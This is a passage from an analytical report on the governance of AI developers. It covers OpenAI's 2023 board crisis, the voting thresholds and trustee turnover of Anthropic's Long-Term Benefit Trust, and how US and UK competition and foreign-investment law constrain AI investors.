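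The chapter suggests giving employees more shares when a company meets safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and share awards that typically pay out after three years would do little about a danger decades away. The chapter also considers debt that converts into equity if the company abandons its mission. The company could use the borrowed money to pay staff in cash, and the threat of conversion would give existing shareholders a reason to protect the mission. But few investors would want such debt on the scale an AI developer needs.

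Tallarita puts more weight on investors, arguing that AI companies need so much money that investors will demand control rights. He cites pressure from Microsoft and Thrive in 2023. He also thinks a company with a serious social purpose must limit its executives' power as well as its investors', according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). But even a well-protected board may neglect its mission. A contract can ban particular transactions but cannot specify when to dismiss a chief executive, and state attorneys general have too few staff to police nonprofits closely. Tallarita would therefore give outsiders the power and the incentive to enforce the mission, and require AI laboratories to disclose as much as listed companies do.

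Outside enforcers could help when directors are lax. They could have done less for OpenAI's board in 2023, which had already fired Altman but could not keep him out. A court might have stopped the board from reinstating him, but it could hardly have forced 700 employees to stay.

In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (2025), Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir argue more broadly that companies combining investors with a public mission have no enforceable accountability and inherit the weaknesses of both for-profits and nonprofits. They say directors appointed to serve the public usually lack financial leverage, which makes their influence "largely symbolic." That goes too far for OpenAI, where the directors removed a chief executive against the wishes of its largest investor, although they could not keep the company together without him.

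### Power to dismiss and power to continue

The board twice found a new chief executive within a day, but it could not so easily replace 700 specialists, Microsoft's servers or the cash OpenAI was still waiting to receive. Microsoft could use this dependence to put pressure on the board without holding a seat on it, simply by offering the staff jobs.

A board in that position could prepare by keeping a cash reserve and a second computing supplier. A developer that spends $200 million a month, for example, would need $2.4 billion to last a year without new money. Holding that much cash would slow its research, and splitting its computing between suppliers might cost it a discount. Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him before Altman's dismissal. A warning might have reassured Microsoft, but it would have given Microsoft and Altman time to organize against the vote.

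The board would have done less harm by explaining its decision. It publicly accused Altman of a lack of candor but did not give employees the detailed complaints that Sutskever had collected. Employees had to choose between Altman, whom they knew, and directors who asked for their trust without showing them the evidence. Much of that evidence became public only at the trial in 2026.

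## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock listing, 2021 to mid-2026

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, relies on trustees to protect its mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of the directors who oversee the business, whereas at OpenAI the people protecting the mission sat on the board themselves. If enough of Anthropic's stockholders agree, they can take away the trustees' powers, which OpenAI's investors could never do to its board. When Anthropic prepared to list its shares in 2026, outsiders still could not tell exactly how this override worked.

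### How the trust works

Anthropic's 2021 funding documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, according to Anthropic, lawyers and company leaders looked for weaknesses in the design, and the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. The stock has almost no financial value and mainly gives the trust the power to elect and remove a set number of directors.

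The trust could choose one of the five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The charter required the last step by May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, if that came sooner. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven and gave the trust four of the seats. It phased in the trust's power because it thought young companies work best with few people involved in decisions, and because it wanted time to correct an experimental design.

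Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it has a stated purpose and no named beneficiaries. Its purpose mirrors the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance stockholders' returns with the company's mission. The trustees therefore never have to ignore investors, and Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees could always choose to put investors first. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had no duty to weigh profit.

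The trust can have up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first five, and sitting trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. According to Anthropic, trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service. They can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly excessive cost. The right to request information addresses one weakness of OpenAI's board in 2023, which relied on executives to keep it informed, although trustees still have to know what to ask for.

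According to Fried and Reiter, the trust can veto only one corporate decision, a change to the company's stated public benefit. It gets only five days' notice of certain other major actions, including a transfer of shares carrying at least half of the votes and, under a later version of the charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Trustees who object have to work through the directors they elected, whom they can apparently remove at any time.

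Until September 2026 the charter also limited what the trust's directors could do alone. Some decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, could require the consent of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the board. The trust's directors could not reach 61% by themselves, because three of five directors make 60% and four of seven make 57%. If the list was long, the trust's majority could block major decisions but needed another director's support to make them.

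### The votes needed to override the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust's rights. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can also override the trustees and make a change without them. Anthropic's stated reason for the override is that a new kind of institution rarely works perfectly at the first attempt.

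The 2024 charter set the thresholds for that supermajority. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds (Stein-Perlman 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*). Stockholders could meet them either in a single vote or by winning three separate votes. Both options became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

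| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote of all voting shares | 75% | 85% |
| Three votes, all required: | | |
| – Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| – Series A preferred stock, from the 2021 round | Majority | 50% |
| – Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

The counts leave out the trust's Class T stock and all non-voting preferred stock.

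Investors cannot use the second route without the founders. If the seven founders held equal numbers of voting shares, four of them would have been enough for the required majority before November 2025. After that, six would have been needed, so any two could have blocked the change.

The founders may also have been able to block the single vote. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 estimate that each founder owned slightly less than 2% of Anthropic's equity, or about 13% together. Blocking an 85% vote takes more than 15% of the votes. If all the founders' shares were voting shares and 30% of the company's equity had no votes, their 13% of the equity would carry 18.6% of the votes. With all their shares voting, they would have a veto whenever non-voting stock made up more than about 14% of the equity.

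Fried and Reiter present the override mainly as a protection for investors, although they note that the founders might block it. On these numbers, it looks more like a power for founders and investors to use together. If the trust had delayed a profitable model, investors would probably have failed to override it if the founders supported the delay, but would have found it much easier if the founders also wanted the release.

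### Whether the trust has to agree

Stein-Perlman read the 2024 charter as letting stockholders and directors change the trust's rights without the trustees' consent. Amending the Class T provisions required a stockholder vote that met the charter's thresholds and the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so at least two of the three elected by the trust would have had to agree. Stockholders could not avoid this requirement by dismissing those directors, because only the trust could remove them without cause.

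loops, a user of the forum LessWrong, read the version of the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and reached a different conclusion. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) reports that nothing in that charter would let other stockholders override the trust. One clause allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any override must be in the separate agreement that governs the trust.

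The two were reading different versions, which only partly explains their disagreement. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar difficulty in 2024. One clause seemed to keep the Class T stock in existence until the trust chose to convert it, and another seemed to bar Anthropic from weakening the trust's rights while the stock existed. Together, these clauses would have made the thresholds for amending those rights nearly pointless, so Stein-Perlman suspected a misreading and set the problem aside. Delaware's default class vote also favors loops's reading, since the trust holds all the Class T stock and could vote down an amendment that would worsen its rights.

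In the lawyers' own account, however, Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the other key agreements all use the same amendment procedures, including the stockholder vote that does not require the trustees' consent.

The accounts are consistent if the override works by changing the trust agreement. If 85% of the votes could rewrite that agreement, stockholders could replace the trustees or instruct them how to act, and the trust would give whatever consent the charter requires. The requirement for 75% of the board would then protect the trust against a direct amendment of the charter but might not protect it against this indirect route. Only the trust agreement could confirm this, and Anthropic had not published it when loops wrote in October 2026. Two other agreements that affected the trust's power were also private.

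| Agreement | What outsiders knew | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | Trustees serve one-year terms; a supermajority of stockholders can amend it | The exact vote required, and any limits on choosing trustees or removing directors |
| Voting Agreement | It defines who counts as a founder, and the trust appears to be a party | Whether it binds the trust to elect particular directors |
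| Investors' Rights Agreement | It listed decisions subject to the 61% rule | Which decisions those were |

The supermajority percentages in the trust agreement were also uncertain. Anthropic had said that the required supermajorities would rise as the trust's power phased in, but the charter's thresholds rose only once, a year after the phase-in had ended. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement, in which case the agreement's thresholds differed from the charter's. Fried and Reiter still called the supermajority "unspecified" in May 2026.

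### Investors with money but no votes

Leaving non-voting stock out of the count matters because some of Anthropic's largest investors held it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares, describes the holders of its non-voting common stock as primarily "strategic business partners." That description fits Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Amazon's investment had reached $8 billion by November 2024, according to a reader's comment on the forum copy of *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*.

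If the two companies had received ordinary shares, investments of that size could have given them enough votes to block an override, or to pass one with a few allies. Non-voting shares let Anthropic take the money without giving two competitors that power. The terms probably suited the investors too, since competition authorities have more reason to treat a large stake as control if it comes with votes.

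Amazon and Google had leverage through commercial contracts instead. Both rent computing power to Anthropic and sell access to its Claude models through their cloud services, and limits on voting rights don't affect the leverage this gives them. But Anthropic could turn to the other supplier if one made demands, whereas OpenAI in 2023 depended on Microsoft alone.

Under the terms in the 2026 filing, non-voting shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Large sales would therefore give outside investors more votes and reduce the founders' share of the vote.

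When Anthropic created the trust, it also created a board seat to represent investors in its 2023 funding round and later rounds. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held the seat in 2026.

The trust did not stop Anthropic from raising money. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and a round in May valued it at $965 billion. Because demand for the shares was so high, these valuations do not show whether the trust or its override affected what investors would pay.

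### A slow start on the board

The trust was due to elect its first director in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. That summer Stein-Perlman complained that the trust had left another board seat vacant. In November 2024 the trust gained the right to choose a majority of the board. According to Fried and Reiter, it had filled all four of its seats on the enlarged board by April 2026.

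Accounts differ on who held the trust's four board seats. Fried and Reiter name Kreps, Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. loops puts Chris Liddell in the fourth seat and Amodei in one of the common stockholders' seats, but inferred Liddell's position by elimination. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust used one of its seats for an executive whom the board is supposed to oversee.

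Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left six directors, three of them elected by the trust. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months before the listing, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, and they would have lost a tie if Amodei opposed them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Swiss magazine Bilanz, described the trust as able to block important decisions. Apart from its few vetoes, the trust could do so only through its directors, and the vacancy weakened them while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

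### Turnover among the trustees

The trust also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. The first five trustees were Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. By January 2026, Shah was the only one of the five still serving.

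| Date | Change | Trustees afterward |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names the first trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins Shah and Richard Fontaine; Bahl and Robinson have left | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

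With three trustees, two people could form a majority of the body that chooses most of Anthropic's board. Having so few trustees also makes it easier for them to choose successors who share their views, although the consultation rule gives the company a chance to object.

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026, according to Anthropic. He left seven months later to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*). He gave up his seat to take the job, and nothing suggests that the prospect of it influenced his work as a trustee. But a ban on owning equity cannot remove the incentive that a future salary may create. A waiting period before trustees can work for the company would reduce that incentive.

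The newer trustees are distinguished, but mostly in fields other than AI. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Stubbs is an astrophysicist. Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that Bernanke's appointment brought prestige to a structure that critics still questioned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

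The trustees' backgrounds support that judgment. Since Christiano left, none of the publicly named trustees has been known mainly for technical work on AI safety. The trustees could still hire advisers or elect directors with that expertise. Economists and security experts may also be better than safety researchers at judging some dangers, such as mass unemployment or the theft of a model by a foreign government.

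### The safety decisions of 2026

Anthropic had committed to pausing work on a dangerous model regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. The decision was an early test of the trust, because a safety mission might call for resisting this kind of competitive pressure.

Under Anthropic's original safety policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object but had no vote. Trustees who strongly opposed the change could have replaced the directors they had elected, but they apparently did not. They may have agreed with it. A developer that pauses alone can lose its influence over the industry while others build the same technology, and Anthropic has long argued that it needs to be at the frontier to do useful safety research.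 Or the trustees may have disagreed but thought the issue not worth a fight with the company. Either explanation fits their inaction, which is therefore weak evidence about the trust's strength.

Anthropic also limited the release of its Mythos model in 2026. The trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions, particularly about risks and effects on society, so this decision fell within their role. But the directors and executives had their own reasons for caution, including the harm that misuse could do to customers and the company's reputation. The limited release would be evidence of the trust's influence only if management had wanted a wider one.

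### The charge that the trust is powerless

Before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman suggested that the trust might be powerless. He argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that outsiders could not judge how easily because Anthropic had not published the terms. He also worried about a clause that lets the company, and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust agreement, because they might use it to control the trustees.

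Some of these concerns eased once Stein-Perlman had read the charter. Someone he described as independent told him that the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. Morley and colleagues cite a Delaware statute that permits such clauses. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can go to court, so someone else needs that right. After trying to work out who held which shares, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable." He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let an outsider he trusted read it and report any serious problems.

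Fried and Reiter defend the override more broadly. They expect investors to use it when trustees behave unreasonably, but not when humanity is actually at risk, because investors would suffer in the disaster too. Even those who wanted to use it might fear public anger or government intervention. On this view, the override mainly discourages reckless trustees.

That works best when everyone can see the danger. Suppose the trustees believe a new model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and investors put the chance at 0.1%. The investors could sincerely think a costly delay is unreasonable and vote to end it. The trustees were supposed to be most useful in such a dispute, when the evidence is unclear and one side has a lot of money at stake. The outcome would depend largely on the founders, whose votes could block the override or help pass it.

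The lack of any known attempt to override the trust does not refute Stein-Perlman's charge either, because trustees who expect to lose such a vote have reason to give in before anyone calls one.

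## Competition and foreign-investment law as limits on AI investors, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic chose to sell Amazon and Google shares without votes, but competition and foreign-investment laws limit investors even when a company is willing to give them more power, because companies cannot waive these laws by charter or contract. Between 2023 and 2026, US and UK authorities examined Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, and left all three partnerships in place. The laws still seem to have affected the terms, since an investor without votes or a board seat is less likely to face a review.

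### What the partnership contracts contained

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC asked for the companies' partnership agreements, the reasons behind them, and their practical effects, including on product releases and oversight rights. The companies sent documents until September 2024.

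FTC staff published their findings a year after the orders, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then the three cloud companies had reportedly invested more than $24 billion in the two developers, including $2.55 billion from Google. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term without naming the partnership.

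| Term | What the staff found | What it could mean for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | At least one investor could advise its partner, and at least one got advance notice of important decisions | The investor can object before the developer acts |
| Equal access to models | At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the investor's cloud | The investor's cloud becomes part of every launch |
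| Spending commitments | Anthropic reportedly promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google | Changing suppliers becomes expensive |
| Technical access | Several partnerships gave investors access to models, training methods or source code | The investor can build a competing model |
| Model outputs | At least one investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs | The same |
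| Business data | At least one investor saw its partner's customer numbers | The investor learns how its competitor is doing |

The equal-access term affects safety decisions most directly. A cautious developer might want to release a model to a few thousand of its own customers and watch how they use it before offering it more widely. If the developer must launch the model on the investor's cloud at the same time as on its own service, it has less control over this gradual release. But the term does not force the developer to release anything, and it may allow private tests.

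Spending commitments return much of an investor's money to the investor. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. One cloud company told the FTC it saw limited risk in such a deal because it could keep or resell any computing equipment its partner did not use.

Moving to another cloud also takes time. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later. Amazon and Google rent out chips of their own design that no other cloud offers, so a developer that builds its software around those chips has to rewrite some of it before leaving.

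The staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal, and their study made more about the contracts public without changing them. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and expose sensitive information. Two of the five commissioners disagreed with part of the report, according to the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). Ferguson became the FTC's chair three days later.

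### US law on stakes and shared directors

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, bans buying shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition," even if the buyer does not gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. The Court thought the stake gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer and also sells it computing power is in a similar position.

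But section 7 has an exception for shares bought solely as an investment, as long as the owner does not use them to reduce competition. US law also generally lets a company buy any number of non-voting shares without first notifying the authorities. Amazon and Google therefore had a regulatory reason to accept non-voting shares, in addition to any reason Anthropic had for offering them.

The FTC staff described two ways the partnerships could harm competition. A cloud company might favor its partner and give other AI developers less computing power. Exclusive contracts might keep developers from using other cloud companies, making it harder for those companies to grow. Either harm would depend on what alternatives were available, and the staff did not try to prove either one.

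After a judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, the Justice Department proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Anthropic's need for capital thus helped Google keep its stake, even though Google was building competing models.

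Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing sales. The FTC staff noted that one person had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. That person was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. The staff did not accuse him of breaking the law, and for most of that time OpenAI had few sales that could compete with Microsoft's.

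It was less clear whether section 8 applied to Microsoft, whose representative on OpenAI's board was an observer rather than a director. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. In January 2025, the FTC and the Justice Department argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies cannot avoid section 8 by calling a representative an observer.

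Microsoft probably lost little by giving up the seat. It kept its license and supply contract, and a spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its stakeholders. Section 8 can keep two companies' boards separate, but it does not stop their executives from talking to each other.

### The UK's test of material influence

UK law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) review stakes well short of control if they give an investor "material influence", meaning the ability to affect how a company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction. A stake of 25% or more generally qualifies, and a smaller one can qualify if it comes with other rights, such as a board seat, according to Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026). A company's dependence on an investor for money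 or computing power can also count as evidence of material influence.

The law recognizes two levels of control above material influence. An investor has de facto control if it can decide the company's policy in practice, and full legal control if it has a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal when an investor first reaches any of these three levels or moves up to a higher one.

At the time of the Anthropic reviews, the CMA had jurisdiction over a deal only if, in addition to the investor's influence, the company being influenced had more than £70 million in UK turnover or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA must also act within four months of the deal's completion or of learning the important facts about it. All three AI partnerships failed at least one of these requirements.

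| Partnership | Decision | Material influence? | Why the review ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google could not materially influence Anthropic's policy |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Too late to review the original influence, and Microsoft had not gained control |

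The CMA noted in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Amazon could consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, and it thought such rights could in principle contribute to material influence. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon also had the right to hear first about a possible change of control so that it could make a counteroffer. This gave Amazon some influence over a sale even without a vote, because another buyer might not want to spend months preparing a bid that Amazon could then beat.

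The CMA did reach a view on Google. It found no material influence in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), mainly for the following reasons:

- Google's shares had no votes, and its loans could convert only into more non-voting shares.
- Google had no right to a board seat.
- Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and they might want different things from Anthropic.
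- Anthropic bought most of its computing power elsewhere, with Amazon as its primary cloud provider.
- Google's agreements to supply computing, distribute models and provide funding did not let it veto Anthropic's commercial decisions.

The CMA also read the companies' internal documents. It found that the two companies were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, but saw no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google. These findings are better evidence of Anthropic's independence than the share terms alone, though they mainly concern commercial policy. The CMA was not looking for pressure over safety tests, and it published its decision with many passages removed.

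### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after Altman's dismissal and return. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged. By then it was too late to review that influence, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

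Microsoft's formal rights were modest, and its vetoes mostly protected the value of its investment. The earlier contracts had also allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never used that right, and the 2023 contracts left it out. Microsoft therefore had less formal power over the board in November 2023 than in 2019.

Microsoft's informal power over OpenAI was greater than its formal power. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its funding and exclusive supply of computing power to put pressure on OpenAI. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA's published account leaves out Microsoft's response, so it does not prove that Microsoft blocked the deal. Apple also approached OpenAI that year, and Microsoft appears to have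 accepted an agreement between Apple and OpenAI.

OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it made a new submission on Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of ways Microsoft had exerted influence. OpenAI was negotiating a restructuring with Microsoft by then and may have wanted a regulator's help, so its revised account is not neutral evidence. But the CMA found support for that account in internal documents from both companies.

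The CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. Microsoft had little direct contact with OpenAI's directors after they dismissed Altman. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it also gave weight to the staff's petition and the executives' efforts. Microsoft commented on possible new directors through Altman, but its views were not decisive.

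In its decision, the CMA also distinguished influence over OpenAI's business from influence over its research. The CMA said OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide resources among research, safety and products. Microsoft's influence seems to have been strongest over where models ran and which companies OpenAI worked with. If so, OpenAI kept much of its technical independence but could not freely choose its hardware, and a shortage of computing power can limit research as much as an investor's order can.

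The investigation took 15 months from the CMA's first announcement, a length that *Open and shut*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes as hard to explain. Almost all of the work came before the formal inquiry. The CMA launched that inquiry on March 4, 2025, and announced its decision the next day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

The partnership changed while the CMA was investigating. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and arranged a $4.4 billion bank credit line. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, but it kept exclusivity for the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI could then get computing power through Stargate, a data center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Microsoft and OpenAI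 revised their contract again when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

The CMA relied partly on these changes in finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The inquiry may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen its terms, but OpenAI's growing need for computing power could explain the new arrangement on its own.

### Plans to narrow the UK test

In January 2026 the UK government proposed replacing the open-ended test of material influence with a closed list of factors. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* calls the current test "notoriously expansive." A closed list would help investors predict whether a stake might lead to a review, and could make it easier for developers to raise money.

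The proposed list of factors might change little for AI partnerships, since it would include commercial, financial and consultancy arrangements and access to confidential strategic information. In *Refining the UK competition regime*, Macfarlanes argues that the CMA could still have opened its AI inquiries under the proposals. The information factor might even widen the test, because many passive investors receive strategic information.

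The UK government announced a Competition Reform Bill in May 2026, before it had formally responded to the consultation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. The bill would give the CMA's board a role in merger decisions, as Menon (2026) reported in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*.

### Screening foreign investors

Competition authorities examine whether an investor will weaken competition, while foreign-investment authorities examine whether it could threaten national security. Some foreign-investment authorities look closely at ways of influencing a company that its charter may not cover.

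The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments led by the Treasury. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. Since a 2018 law, it can also review smaller stakes in companies that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A smaller stake falls under this power if it gives the investor at least one of three things:

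- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate someone to one;
- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a say in decisions about the technology or data, other than by voting shares.

CFIUS could review a fund's purchase of 1% of a developer if it came with an observer seat, but might not review a purchase of 8% with no special rights. Before it clears a deal, CFIUS can set conditions, such as requiring the investor to give up a board seat or keep its staff away from technical files. Only the president can block a deal outright.

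Two cases involve makers of AI chips. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its stake in Rain AI, a startup that Altman had also backed. Cerebras, a larger chip company, planned to sell shares to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that was also its biggest customer. The companies changed the plan so that G42 would get non-voting shares, and CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025. G42 could still influence Cerebras by buying fewer chips.

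Gulf funds have mostly invested in AI developers without seeking formal control. In 2024 a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. MGX invested in OpenAI later that year. Such passive stakes give developers access to very large amounts of capital with little risk of a CFIUS review, but a fund can gain leverage if the developer needs more of its money later.

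The UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, names AI as one of 17 sensitive areas. An investor must notify the government before its shares or votes in a UK company in one of these areas pass 25%, 50% or 75%. Ministers can also examine smaller stakes that bring material influence, and they can impose conditions on a deal or block it. The act covers some technology licenses as well as shares, and in July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The act also applies to British investors, and ministers can act only on national security grounds.

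The European Union leaves the final decision on foreign investments to its member states. Under a 2019 regulation, governments share information about them and the European Commission can give an opinion, but a government does not have to screen investments. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive areas, including AI. The revision would also cover investments that a foreign company makes through a subsidiary in the EU.

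China limits foreign investors in its AI companies. It caps foreign ownership in parts of the internet sector, so many Chinese technology companies raise money abroad through a holding company. Foreign investors own shares in the holding company, which has contracts with the Chinese business but does not own it. Since 2021, foreign investors have also had to notify the government before taking control of a company in important information technology. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with Chinese law.

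The US also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Since January 2025, the Treasury has required investors to report some of these investments and has banned others. A Chinese developer may therefore face less pressure from foreign investors, but it has fewer to choose from. Neither country's rules protect the developer from its own government or domestic investors.

### Domestic investors and safety decisions

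Suppose a US venture fund holds 30% of the votes in a US AI developer and fills two of its seven board seats. The fund owns no other AI company and sells no computing power. The developer wants to test a new model for six more months, but the fund threatens to withhold money unless the developer releases the model now.

The authorities would have a weak case under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, because an early release offers customers another product. Section 8 would not apply unless one of the fund's directors also sat on a competitor's board. CFIUS has no power over a domestic investor. The CMA might find material influence, but it would still have to show harm to competition in the UK.

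| Investor in a US developer | Merger law | Shared-director law | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| US venture fund with board seats and no competing business | Unlikely to object | No, unless its director also serves a competitor | No |
| US cloud company with its own AI models and non-voting shares | Possible, but hard to prove | No, if it has no director or observer | No |
| Foreign fund with a small stake and no special rights | Unlikely to object | No | Usually not |
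| Foreign fund with a small stake and an observer seat | Unlikely to object | Only if the observer also serves a competitor | Possible |

Under competition law, an investor with a good safety argument for delaying a release could look more suspicious than one that wanted to skip the tests. If a cloud company with its own models pressed its partner to delay a release, the authorities might suspect that it was protecting its own products, but they would have less reason to object if it pressed for a faster one.

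These laws can still help a developer indirectly by keeping other cloud providers available if one makes demands. But competition among cloud providers also makes it easier for rival developers to catch up, which gives every developer a commercial reason to release sooner.

Stricter enforcement would also cost developers funding. The FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of funding and computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic. If the authorities had banned those investments in 2023, both developers would have had to find billions of dollars elsewhere, perhaps from Gulf funds or venture investors who would have asked for voting rights.

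## OpenAI's recapitalization and the attorneys general's conditions, 2024 to 2026

Competition authorities left Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in place, but state officials had more power over OpenAI under charity law because a nonprofit controlled the business. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization that replaced investors' capped claims with ordinary shares, whose returns are uncapped. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors.

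### Money that depended on a new structure

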